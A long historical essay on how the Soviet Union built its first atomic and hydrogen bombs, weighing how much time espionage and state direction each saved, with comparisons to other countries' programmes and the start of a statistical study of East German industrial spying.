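The project's cost is much harder to establish. Shamberg, an economist who had worked in the Soviet system, offers no total. A sum in roubles would mean little, because the state fixed prices, assigned factories by decree and paid prisoners little or nothing. The rewards give some idea of how far priorities had shifted. After the 1949 test Khariton, the chief designer, received a million roubles, a luxury car, a mansion and a country house. The million roubles equalled a quarter of what Laboratory No. 2 had received in all of 1944, ignoring changes in the rouble's value.

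### Finding the uranium

When the crash programme began, nobody in Moscow knew where the uranium would come from. Holloway calls the mood "kind of a panic". Prospectors knew of some deposits in Central Asia but hadn't developed them, and the old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia looked too small.

The first relief from the uranium shortage came from Germany. In May 1945 a team that included Khariton and the physicist Isaak Kikoin went to the Soviet zone to see what was left of the German atomic project. They found about 100 tons of uranium compounds, some of which the Germans had taken from occupied Belgium. Khariton later recalled Kurchatov telling him that this had saved a year in building the first reactor, according to Holloway, or several years, according to Chernyshev. I would trust the lower figure, though both depend on Khariton's memory, in old age, of a remark.

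American forces had already removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from territory they were about to hand over to the Soviets. General Groves had also ordered the bombing of a German plant that produced uranium metal, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled around 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. But in 1946 the Soviets discovered very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in their zone of Germany. Uranium turned out to be fairly easy to find once a government searched hard enough, although Groves had assumed it was rare.

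An enterprise called Combine No. 6 ran the Central Asian mines. Shamberg gives their output, and the deliveries from East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland, in tons of uranium.

| Year | Central Asia | Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 |

Eastern Europe supplied about four-fifths of the Soviet Union's uranium in the three years up to the end of 1949. Without it, the bomb would probably have come later, unless the state had driven its own miners even harder. The first experimental reactor took about 45 tons of uranium and the first production reactor about 150. Soviet mines in Central Asia produced roughly 200 tons in 1947 and 1948 together, which was barely enough for both reactors before processing losses, and the experimental reactor started up before most of this ore was mined.

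The Soviet Union obtained this uranium through military occupation, which is neither espionage nor state direction in the usual sense. Accounts that divide the credit for the bomb between spies and planners tend to leave it out.

### What the German specialists contributed

About 200 German scientists, engineers and laboratory assistants worked on the project, and by the end of 1948 it had around 300 Germans, including skilled workers. Shamberg says the Soviet authorities offered them contracts, but Holloway says the Soviet Union "took" them. Refusing an occupying army can't have been easy. Two groups, under the inventor Manfred von Ardenne and the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, moved into converted sanatoriums on the Black Sea to study isotope separation.

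The most useful of the German specialists was Nikolaus Riehl, a chemist born in St Petersburg who knew how to make pure uranium metal. He worked at Plant No. 12 near Moscow, which turned captured German uranium into blocks for the first reactor. He was the only German to receive the title Hero of Socialist Labour for work on the bomb.

The other Germans had less effect on the first bomb, because most worked on enriching uranium and the bomb used plutonium. Soviet officials also kept them away from weapon design. When the new enrichment plant ran into trouble, its managers brought in some of the Germans for advice. The Germans spent two days looking round, said they had never seen anything on such a scale, and could suggest nothing. Chernyshev gives the Germans more credit, and counts the scientists on the Black Sea among the developers of the plant's technology.

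### From ore to the test

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium. Kurchatov had to choose between graphite and heavy water. The physicist Abram Alikhanov pressed for heavy-water reactors, which needed only a tenth to a fifteenth as much uranium, a strong argument in a country that was short of it. Kurchatov chose graphite because he expected Soviet industry to produce plutonium a year earlier with graphite reactors. He seems to have been right, since Alikhanov's laboratory did not complete its first experimental heavy-water reactor until April 1949.

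Graphite was also a problem, because even slight impurities absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. The Moscow Electrode Plant had to replace all its equipment to make graphite that was pure enough. In the summer of 1946 Kurchatov's staff began testing uranium blocks in a large army tent. They built and took apart four trial assemblies, and the fifth became the F-1, the first reactor in Europe. It contained about 400 tons of graphite and started up on 25 December 1946.

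Kurchatov hadn't waited for that result. Engineers were already designing the production reactor, called "A", and builders had started on the site in the Urals. If the F-1 had shown the physics was wrong, much of this work would have been wasted. A profit-seeking firm would have found that gamble hard to justify, and I think central control did save time here.

Reactor A reached full power on 22 June 1948 but broke down repeatedly, and in January 1949 the operators shut it down for major repairs. Holloway recalls a year-long stoppage, but according to Shamberg's more detailed chronology, the reactor was running again by the end of March.

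The next plant, "B", dissolved the irradiated uranium in acid and extracted the plutonium. It started work in December 1948. Each ton of uranium yielded only about 100 grams of plutonium and took more than 11 tons of nitric acid and 2,000 tons of cooling water to process. Shamberg puts the plutonium in a typical charge at about 5 kilograms, so one bomb required around 50 tons of irradiated uranium. A third plant, "V", turned the plutonium into metal. It sent Kurchatov a first piece of 8.7 grams in April 1949, and finished the two hemispheres for the bomb in early August.

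Meanwhile Khariton's designers worked at KB-11, a new laboratory in the closed town of Sarov, about 400 kilometres from Moscow. In 1947 it had only 36 researchers and 86 engineers and technicians. They had the American design to work from, but they still set off more than 100 tons of explosives while developing their version. By January 1949, Shamberg writes, they had solved all the design problems.

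The designers were ready roughly seven months before the plutonium was. They ran a large programme of tests until August, some of which may have been essential. But the bomb exploded within weeks of the plutonium hemispheres being finished, which strongly suggests that fissile material was the last thing holding up the test. Any design time that the spies saved beyond what was needed to have the design ready by then did not bring the test forward.

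The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Beria and Kurchatov first reported its force as at least 10,000 tons of TNT. The Americans were astonished that the test came so early, but it was late by the Soviet timetable. The original plan was to test a bomb in 1947, and a decree of June 1946 required experimental models by 1 September 1947. In February 1948 the government admitted that the designers had missed their dates and set a new deadline of 1 March 1949, which the project also missed.

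The two-year delay was due more to an overambitious plan than to poor work. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in about the time the Americans took, in a ruined country with hardly any uranium. According to Chernyshev, Stalin accepted the delay without punishing anyone severely, which is surprising given the project's reputation.

### What central control cost

Beria managed people partly through fear. The enrichment plant at Verkhne-Neivinsk was failing because its machines kept breaking down and the uranium gas decomposed inside them. Beria gave the staff three months to fix it and told them to "prepare rusks", meaning dried bread to take to prison, if they failed. Before leaving, he also arranged for leading chemists to help. The plant then got new motors, replacement machinery and a workshop to produce dry air. The chemists are at least as likely as the threat to have solved the problem. Even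 then the plant could enrich uranium only to 75 per cent, and a second plant with a 6,000-ton electromagnet had to complete the enrichment. The Soviet Union didn't test a bomb with enriched uranium until 1951.

The best-known story about Beria is that the scientists were ranked on a list. If the first test failed, the leading ones would be shot and the rest sent to prison, and if it succeeded, the same ranking would decide who got which medal. Khariton and a co-author repeated the story on the word of project veterans. Holloway doubts it because nobody has found such a list, but thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position. They had good reason to worry, since each atomic plant had a secret policeman known as Beria's representative, and one of them told Khariton that a great many letters had come in denouncing him.

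Beria knew no physics and couldn't check what the scientists told him. Copying the American bomb appealed to him because it gave him something to compare their work with. When he was shown a piece of plutonium, he asked how he could know what it was. When he was told that it was warm to the touch, he replied that someone might have heated it. After the 1949 explosion, he anxiously asked a physicist who had watched an American test whether the two looked the same.

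Copying gave Stalin his first bomb with less risk, but it may have somewhat delayed a much better one. Khariton said his team had to slow work on its own design, which it tested in 1951. That bomb weighed about half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful.

Secrecy forced people to repeat work. Kurchatov couldn't tell his staff that an answer had come from abroad, so they had to find it themselves, and many assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem. Some of this repetition was a useful check, but the secrecy went far beyond what was needed to protect the spies. In August 1953, a design manager at Sarov didn't know that the device he had helped to build was a hydrogen bomb. Leaning on it just after the prime minister had announced a hydrogen bomb, he marvelled that the country must have another secret centre.

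The plutonium workers suffered the most. Chernyshev writes that hundreds of them received radiation doses of around 1,000 roentgens, which would normally be fatal if absorbed all at once. Half were girls and young women. His article otherwise celebrates the project, so he had no motive to exaggerate.

### The physicists who were already there

Shamberg puts pre-war physics first among the reasons for Soviet success. Abram Ioffe's institute in Leningrad had trained Kurchatov, Khariton and many of the project's other leaders. In 1937 scientists at another Leningrad institute were experimenting with Europe's first cyclotron. In 1940 Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. By 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, but the German invasion prevented them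 from publishing the result.

Soviet physicists had built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper for the memorandum that started the British bomb project. So the Soviet physicists could get quite far from open literature alone, but they lacked uranium and official interest. Most of their colleagues thought that practical atomic energy was at least 15 or 20 years away, and the defence ministry ignored a bomb proposal from physicists in Kharkov. Khariton later said that the Kharkov design could not have worked.

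Shamberg relies heavily on memoirs by the scientists, who in the 1990s were arguing with retired spies over who deserved the credit. But the scientists' record supports their claim, since they checked the stolen design and then produced a better one.

The project also had very few specialists. Chernyshev counts about 140 physicists working on nuclear problems at the end of 1945, and just over 100 specialists in the chemistry of radioactive materials. By 1949 new university departments were producing 760 graduates a year for the project, too late to contribute much to the first bomb. The state could raise the number of uranium miners from hundreds to hundreds of thousands in six years, but it couldn't increase the number of experienced physicists nearly as quickly. It had to rely on those it already had, who were available because the government had funded physics institutes since 1918, though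 usually poorly, when most people thought nuclear research had no practical use.

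## How much time each saved, judged by estimates and other countries' bombs

Most published estimates of the time spies saved the Soviet Union lie between one and three years. They all measure how much longer Stalin's crash programme would have taken without stolen information. Almost nobody has estimated how much time the crash programme itself saved.

### The estimates and where they come from

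The most cited figure comes from David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the fullest study of the Soviet project in English, but later writers report it differently. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, cites Holloway for a saving of "a year or two". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that looks for lessons about AI in atomic espionage, cites him for two to three years. It quotes a different passage, where Holloway writes that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union "could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952" without intelligence. Counting from the Soviet test in August 1949, that implies a saving of 16 to 40 months. Two to three years is the natural reading, but "a year or two" isn't far off.

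Holloway shows no calculation there, and the words "best estimates" suggest he partly relied on other people's judgement. The essay calls his figure a subjective guess that deserves a little deference because he knows the project so well, which seems fair. In his 2018 interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he gave no number, saying only that the Soviets would have gone "more slowly" without intelligence.

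The physicist Georgii Flerov, a veteran of the Soviet bomb project, told an interviewer in 1989 that the spies had saved "one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). He was guessing, since he had never seen any of the stolen papers and couldn't say how the spies had saved that time or with what information. He also had a reason to guess low, because he resented the credit that the security service was claiming.

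Yuli Khariton, who had read the papers, gave a higher estimate. Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, quotes him at 89: "It brought forward our explosion by two or three years." Khariton was as angry with the old spies as Flerov was. In *The Khariton version*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, had produced the first bomb. He had strong reason to play down the papers' value, which makes his figure the most persuasive of these estimates.

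The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reports that a senior official of Russia's foreign intelligence service also played down the spies' role, admitting the thefts but insisting that Soviet physicists did most of the work. The Federation of American Scientists says spying saved the Soviets about two years "according to some estimates", but doesn't say whose. Writers on the subject often repeat each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

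None of these people explains what would have taken the extra time. Plutonium is the most plausible answer. Holloway says that Klaus Fuchs's information on how readily plutonium splits by itself (spontaneous fission) was totally new to the Soviet physicists, who had no samples to measure. This property had forced the Americans to abandon their plutonium gun bomb. Without the warning, Soviet designers might have planned on a gun too. They would then have discovered the problem and turned to implosion only after their first reactor started up at the end of 1946 and gave them plutonium to test. Los Alamos needed a year of frantic work to get from that discovery to a test, and the Soviet laboratory was far smaller, so a delay of a year or two is easy to imagine. But Flerov had helped discover spontaneous fission in uranium, so his colleagues would have known to look for it in plutonium.

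In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), as summarised in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Michael Gordin argues that it is an open question whether the spies saved any time, because Soviet teams checked and adapted the stolen data so laboriously. He is sure only that they saved "much uncertainty". The essay replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. Khariton's testimony supports both views, since he said that his people had to redo all the calculations and also that the papers saved years.

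Stolen information that only removed the risk of failure would still have saved time on average, so certainty and time are less separate than Gordin's argument implies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the stolen design a Soviet implosion bomb had a one-in-four chance of failing its first test, and that a failure would have caused a two-year delay. The most likely delay would then have been zero, but the average delay would have been six months.

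The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa thought copying would waste time. He wrote to Stalin in November 1945 that "the American way is very long and expensive", and that the country should find its own. If he was right, the stolen papers did harm by making the American way look safe. But nobody ever found a shorter way, and every country that has built a bomb since has needed the same sort of reactors or enrichment plants.

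The nearest thing to an estimate for state direction comes from General Groves, who turned out to be a poor judge of Soviet industry. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves told the War Department in September 1945 that the Soviets would need three years for the science. They would then need another five years to solve the industrial problems with a major effort, or seven to ten at a normal peacetime pace. By that reckoning, a major effort would save two to five years, which is more than most people credit to the spies.

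### Why American forecasts are a poor baseline

In 1948 and 1949 the CIA's "most probable" date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviets tested one almost four years earlier. That difference measures only the error in the forecast, which could have had causes other than espionage, though it was natural to blame the spies after Fuchs's arrest.

These estimates were very uncertain, and even Groves's own changed within months. A month after his September estimate, he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending entirely on how hard it tried. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and probably 20.

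He had taken advice from the companies that built his plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports that a DuPont official said in a May 1945 telephone call that Soviet workers had let the machinery of an ammonia plant "pound itself to death". At a meeting on 1 June, DuPont's president guessed that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build something like the Hanford plutonium works, even if they had the basic plans. A vice-president of Union Carbide estimated that a gaseous diffusion plant would take them ten years. The first Soviet production reactor reached full power less than three years after the crash programme began, and a diffusion plant was enriching uranium, though badly, by about 1949.

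Groves stated his reasoning most clearly in a 1948 magazine article, where he wrote that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent it the complete blueprints of the Manhattan Project in 1945. His forecast therefore already assumed that stolen blueprints would make little difference. When the Soviets built a bomb six years before that decade was up, the natural conclusion was that he had misjudged Soviet industry, so his error can't be used to estimate how much the blueprints helped.

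The CIA's forecast went wrong in a different way. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) explains that its analysts started from the American timetable and adjusted it for a supposed shortage of uranium. They made no allowance for espionage, but they also made none for the Smyth Report and other published information, or for the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. They knew about the German scientists but decided that, without good ore, the scientists would not matter much. Their first estimate, in October 1946, put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. With further study they moved towards the later date, so their estimates became more precise but less accurate. They repeated their estimate of mid-1953 on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

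The uranium error was probably the most important, and the agency had the evidence to correct it. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for calcium that pure was making uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts calculated that this would feed two large plutonium reactors, but they dismissed the idea because pre-war geological surveys indicated that the Soviets didn't have that much ore.

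Gordin thinks the forecasters' biggest omission was Stalin. Groves had correctly identified what would slow the project down, including the uranium shortage and the wrecked economy. But he considered how the Soviet economy would behave under normal circumstances, while Stalin could starve the civilian economy and strip factories from occupied countries. If Gordin is right, state direction explains much of the gap between forecast and outcome.

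Some of the physicists' forecasts provide a better baseline. In October 1945 Leo Szilard told Congress that the Soviets might need six years to build a bomb. In 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who had met or read their Soviet colleagues and respected them, said that several countries could build one in five. Both forecasts point to 1951. The physicists didn't know about the spies but knew what the Smyth Report contained, so their forecasts come close to predicting how long a Soviet project would have taken without espionage. They agree well with Holloway's estimate of 1951 or 1952.

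Gordin warns that the physicists were partly lucky, because they thought of the bomb as a physics problem and physics wasn't what held the Soviets up. He also notes that people were still predicting "five years" in 1948, as they had in 1945, and that forecasters seldom specified whether they meant a first test or a stockpile. The physicists' forecasts therefore only weakly support an estimate of about two years.

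### Britain, France, China and Pakistan

We can also judge the estimates by comparing countries that had different kinds of help. The table shows the time from the decision to build a bomb, as historians usually date it, to the first test.

| Country | Outside knowledge | Decision | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | British research | early 1942 | July 1945 | 3.5 |
| Soviet Union | Stolen design, Smyth Report | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 |
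| Britain | Los Alamos veterans | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.8 |
| France | Veterans of the Canadian project | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5.1 |
| China | Soviet aid until 1960 | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9.8 |
| Pakistan | Stolen centrifuge designs, Chinese bomb design | January 1972 | May 1998 | 26.3 |

As Gordin points out, no country has ever beaten the Manhattan Project's time, even though every later country knew more at the start than the Americans had. This suggests that a follower's knowledge mostly makes up for having less money and industry. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked with Fuchs on the British project, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that the Soviets took about as long as the Americans with a much smaller industrial base, in a country devastated by war. He thought this was impressive, even with the secret information.

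Britain is the most useful comparison. About twenty scientists from the British delegation had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who later led the British design. They brought home practical skills that are hard to learn from stolen papers. Fuchs, who worked at the British atomic research centre until his arrest, helped with the British bomb as well as the Soviet one. Britain could also get uranium from the Belgian Congo. Yet it took almost two years longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb. It had no plutonium metal from its own reactors until the spring of 1952, about half a year before its test, so the British designers were waiting for material much as the Soviet ones had.

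The obvious explanation is that Britain gave the bomb lower priority. Clement Attlee's government was nearly bankrupt, was also paying for houses and a health service, and could not send prisoners to build reactors. If Britain had the knowledge without the crash programme, the extra two years are an estimate of how much time the crash programme saved. The estimate is rough, because Britain was also an American ally and under less threat. The start date is debatable too. Ministers approved a plutonium-producing reactor in December 1945, more than a year before they formally decided to build a bomb, and counting from then makes the gap nearly three years.

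France had no weapon designers from Los Alamos and, as far as anyone knows, no stolen bomb design. Several of its leading nuclear scientists had worked on the wartime reactor project in Canada and knew how to extract plutonium. France tested its first bomb just over five years after secretly deciding to build one in December 1954. At the same pace from August 1945, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without spies in late 1950, which suggests that espionage saved it about a year.

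But France had advantages over a Soviet project without spies that helped its programme go faster. It already had a plutonium reactor under construction when it made the decision, while the Soviets in 1945 had no working reactor. France was also richer, and by 1955 governments had published a great deal about reactors that was secret ten years earlier. On the other hand, Stalin's crash programme would have favoured the Soviets, because French governments were hesitant and changed often. The comparison is compatible with the spies having saved one year, three years or perhaps no time at all.

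As an ally, the Soviet Union openly gave China far more help than any spy could provide. Soviet experts trained Chinese engineers, and Soviet factories supplied equipment for the enrichment plant at Lanzhou. The Soviet government had also promised a sample bomb, but it broke that promise in June 1959 and withdrew its experts in the summer of 1960. China tested its own uranium implosion bomb four years later.

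Almost ten years was slow for a country with so much help. The main reason was surely that China had a tiny industrial base and few trained people. Midway through the programme, it also suffered the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise at speed. It is perhaps surprising that the programme succeeded. Soviet aid left China with a half-finished enrichment plant and a generation of trained engineers, and the state kept paying for the rest during the famine. Neither the aid nor the state's determination looks sufficient alone.

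Pakistan's 26 years overstates the time it needed to build a bomb, because the government waited to test until India did in May 1998. American officials believed Pakistan could assemble a bomb by the late 1980s, which makes the real figure about 15 years. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, while working for a Dutch company, copied designs for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235. He also brought home lists of the firms that supplied the parts. Unlike the Soviet spies, he mainly stole information for making fissile material.

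Khan's theft probably saved more time than Fuchs's. Pakistan's other route to a bomb was to extract plutonium in a plant that France had agreed to sell, but France backed out in 1978. Without the centrifuges, Pakistan might have waited many more years for material. Captured German and Austrian specialists had developed the basic centrifuge design in the Soviet Union, and one of them, Gernot Zippe, rebuilt it from memory in the West after his release. Even with the centrifuges and a Chinese bomb design, Pakistan took around a decade from Khan's return to get a usable bomb. Its weak industry and Western controls on the parts it needed explain some of that time.

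We can't measure how much time espionage and state direction each saved by comparing six countries that differ in almost everything, but the comparison does make some claims harder to believe. Britain's programme shows that excellent knowledge of the design doesn't guarantee speed, and China's shows that generous aid doesn't either. If the Soviet Union had received the same information from Fuchs but run its programme as Britain did, it would very probably have tested its first bomb later than 1949.

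### Does authoritarian rule slow a programme down?

Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues recall in *Book Review Roundtable* that the success of Stalin's crash programme surprised Americans, partly because many of them, including scientists, thought an ideological dictatorship could not manage research on that scale. The political scientist Jacques Hymans later made a more careful version of this argument in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). By his count, all seven countries that started a serious weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years.

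Hymans blames management, because most of the later projects belonged to states with weak institutions, where the ruler could interfere as he liked. Such rulers set impossible deadlines, promote loyal people over competent ones, and play their scientists off against each other, so the scientists stop reporting bad news and lose their commitment to the work. His main example is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein spent lavishly on a bomb for more than a decade without getting one. On this view, more state direction can easily slow a project down.

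The timing has other explanations. Later projects were mostly in poorer countries, and they faced export controls, inspections and sometimes bombing, which the early ones did not. Hymans's two groups differ in too many ways for the averages to show which explanation is right.

Stalin's project is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because Beria interfered less with the science than his methods suggest. He threatened engineers with prison, and the project had impossible deadlines and secret policemen in every plant. But Holloway describes how a party commission came to the weapons laboratory after the physicist Lev Altshuler had openly defended genetics, which the regime had condemned. Khariton told Beria that he needed Altshuler, and Beria let him stay. Khariton told Higgins that Beria was a terrible man and an excellent organiser, who quickly understood what was needed and helped to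 get it.

Under Stalin, the charlatan Trofim Lysenko won political backing and destroyed Soviet genetics. Marxist philosophers also attacked modern physics, in the 1930s and again after the war, but the second time the authorities stopped them because they needed the physicists. According to the New York Review of Books, when Stalin turned on the country's Jews in his last months, he spared the Jewish physicists working on the bomb.

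So the Soviet case counts against the simple claim that dictatorships can't build bombs, but it gives some support to the mechanism Hymans describes. Stalin's scientists succeeded where he protected them from his own system. Hymans says something similar about China, which he discusses at length because it is a difficult case for his argument. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the Chinese programme, shielded its scientists from the worst of the political campaigns.

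This reasoning risks being circular. If we infer from every success that the scientists were protected, and from every failure that they weren't, no case could count against the theory. To test it properly, someone would have to judge how much freedom the scientists had without knowing how their project turned out. The two successes do show that a brutal state can leave its experts alone when it badly wants what they are making.

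### The hydrogen bomb as a second test

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until they fuse, releasing far more energy. The Soviet hydrogen bomb is a good second test because Fuchs also passed on information about this weapon, but that information was mostly wrong.

In the American physicist Edward Teller's early design, the classical Super, an atomic bomb was supposed to ignite one end of a tube of liquid hydrogen fuel and the burning would spread along it, but this never worked. In the spring of 1951, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam came up with the design that did. It uses radiation from the atomic bomb to squeeze a separate charge of fuel first, a process called radiation implosion.

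Soviet intelligence was already reporting on the Super in 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. In April 1946 Fuchs attended a conference on it at Los Alamos. In 1947 his Soviet contact asked him about "the tritium bomb". Fuchs hadn't used that phrase, so he suspected that Moscow had other sources. In 1948 he handed over what he knew.

Americans argued about the value of this information long before they had any Soviet evidence. In May 1952 Hans Bethe wrote to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that it was close to worthless, because every important point of the early American programme had been wrong and anyone who followed it would fail as well. But Teller thought the Soviets might reach the right idea by modifying the old ones, and he feared that Fuchs had told them about radiation implosion, which the conference had discussed.

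Both were partly right, as Holloway shows in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, drawing on the work of German Goncharov, a Russian weapons designer. Fuchs had passed on the idea of radiation implosion, although he told the FBI that he hadn't. But Soviet scientists in the late 1940s did not see how to use it, and neither did Teller at the time. The Soviet scientists kept trying to make the tube work until early 1954. Goncharov drew on a presidential archive that foreign scholars can't enter, so nobody outside Russia can fully check his account.

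The Soviet authorities also unintentionally ran something close to an experiment when they had two groups working on the hydrogen bomb in 1948. Yakov Zeldovich's group saw the material Fuchs had stolen, and Igor Tamm's group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov, did not. Sakharov came up with a different design, nicknamed the layer cake, that alternated layers of uranium and fusion fuel. With it, Tamm's group produced the first Soviet hydrogen bomb that worked. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953, and it was about twenty times as powerful as the first Soviet atomic bomb.

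The groups weren't fully separate, and one of Tamm's first jobs was to check Zeldovich's calculations. In that sense Sakharov was indirectly responding to the stolen design. If espionage affected Zeldovich's own progress, it may well have hurt it, because his colleagues spent about six years on an idea that the Americans had given up by 1951.

The layer cake could not be scaled up indefinitely, and in the spring of 1954 Sakharov and Zeldovich came up with the equivalent of the Teller-Ulam design. They tested it in November 1955, three years after the Americans. Some writers have suspected that they worked it out from the fallout of American tests. Holloway thinks they didn't, and cites a letter of November 1955 in which the project's leaders told the party leadership that they didn't know whether the Americans had thought of the new principle, though they supposed so. They would hardly have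 written that if they had stolen the idea. Khariton, who had freely credited espionage with helping the atomic bomb project, insisted that the information from America on the hydrogen bomb was all wrong and that his side had developed the weapon independently.

Espionage did affect how urgently the Soviets worked. Fuchs's 1948 report led directly to the two groups. But when the scientists recommended going ahead in the summer of 1949, Beria did nothing for months. President Truman's public announcement on 31 January 1950 that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb prompted Stalin to sign the decrees for a Soviet one within about four weeks.

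Fuchs's information about the atomic bomb was more useful because the device he described in June 1945 was about to work. What he passed on about the hydrogen bomb in 1948 was two-year-old American thinking that turned out to be mistaken. A spy can only take what the leader has, and the follower may not be able to tell good ideas from bad until someone has tested them. In France the opposite happened. It struggled for years with its own hydrogen bomb until 1967, when, by the account of the French weapon scientist Pierre Billaud, a British official told it which of its ideas was right. It tested a bomb the next year.

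### Why a year or two could matter

Important decisions may have fallen within the one or two years that espionage saved. The best-known candidate is Stalin's decision to support the invasion that began the Korean War. He had refused an earlier request from the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, but changed his mind early in 1950, and Kim attacked the South that June. Burr writes that the Soviet bomb "emboldened" Stalin, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that without the spies the war would quite possibly have started later or not at all.

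If the bomb was decisive, espionage didn't have to save much time to matter. Stalin first signalled his approval only about five months after the test, and the invasion came about ten months after it. Even on Flerov's lowest estimate, a project without spies would have tested its bomb after the war began, so it makes little difference here whether spying saved one year or three.

Whether the bomb was decisive is much less clear. Burr's evidence is the Russian scholar Evgueni Bajanov's judgement that Stalin was "more confident of the Communist bloc's strength", which could easily refer to something other than the bomb, such as the communists' victory in the Chinese civil war in October 1949. American troops had also left South Korea in the summer of 1949, and in January 1950 the American secretary of state publicly left the country outside the line that the United States promised to defend.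 Stalin had said in private and in public that atomic bombs didn't decide wars.

Stalin also had very few bombs. Khariton suggested to Higgins that plutonium was so scarce that the Soviet Union had no bombs between its first test and its second, in September 1951. Burr puts the stock at a handful by the end of that year. An empty arsenal can deter an enemy who doesn't know it is empty, but the Soviet government had tried to keep its first test secret, and the world learned of it only because American aircraft picked up the fallout. Stalin may have felt safer with a proven bomb, but it would be going too far to say that he went along with the war because of it.

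The effect on American policy is easier to trace. Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb five months after the Soviet test, when the bomb's supporters were arguing that the Soviets might already be ahead. In April 1950 his officials produced NSC 68, a secret paper that called for a huge increase in military spending, and Burr counts the test among the paper's causes. If the test had come in 1951, supporters of the hydrogen bomb and the spending increase would have lacked one of their strongest arguments, though the Korean War might soon have given them another.

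Theodore Hall, who gave Moscow its second description of the implosion bomb, suggested after his exposure in 1995 that the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early fifties if the Soviet Union had not had one. He had his own conduct to defend, and he admitted that this was "purely hypothetical".

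## A statistical study of East German industrial espionage

Estimates of how much spying helped the Soviet bomb project depend on expert judgement and on comparisons between a handful of countries. East Germany's industrial spying can be studied more systematically, because the country's foreign intelligence service stole information about many industries for two decades, and much more about some than others. Economists can therefore check whether the industries that received more stolen information caught up with West Germany faster.

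Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, found that spying narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany, though the gap stayed very large. They measure total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, which economists often use as a measure of technology. They estimate that without spying, the ratio of East to West German TFP would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Their June 2017 working paper of the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the data and tests in detail but gives a smaller estimate of the total effect.

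### The Stasi's database

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was East Germany's secret police, and its foreign branch, the HVA, ran spies in the West. Western governments banned the sale of many advanced goods to the communist bloc, and East Germany relied more on theft as they tightened the embargo. By the end of 1988 the HVA's science and technology sector had about 260 full-time staff. Most of its informants were engineers and other mid-ranking employees.

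State companies told the Stasi what they wanted. In November 1986, for example, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and two informants delivered material in 1988. The Stasi had a branch office inside the company.

When a document or sample arrived, an evaluator entered its date, its source and some keywords in a database called SIRA, which survived the fall of the regime only by luck. It lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, about 1,500 of them from before 1970. Nearly 3,000 informants supplied the items, but half of them delivered four or fewer. The most productive informant, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and delivered 5,344.

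Glitz and Meyersson assigned as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industries. An item with the keywords "machine building" and "automobile manufacturing" counted once for each industry. About four-fifths of the items matched at least one industry, and two-thirds of those concerned computers and electronics.

For output, workers and investment, they used figures that Gerhard Heske had reconstructed from internal East German records, which the regime had less reason to falsify than its published ones. They then calculated the growth of TFP in each industry as

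growth of output per worker − α × growth of capital per worker

where α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital.

### The main regression

The regression tests whether an industry's productivity gap narrowed in the three years after a large inflow of stolen information. Let G be the gap, meaning the natural logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP. For industry j and year t, the equation is

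G(j, t+3) − G(j, t) = ρ·S(j, t)/Y(j, t) + η·P(j, t) − θ·G(j, t) + λ(j) + π(t) + ε(j, t)

The left side is the change in the gap over the next three years. On the right:

- S is the number of items about the industry that arrived in the previous three years, and Y is the industry's East German output in millions of euros. A negative ρ means that the gap narrowed more where spies had delivered more.
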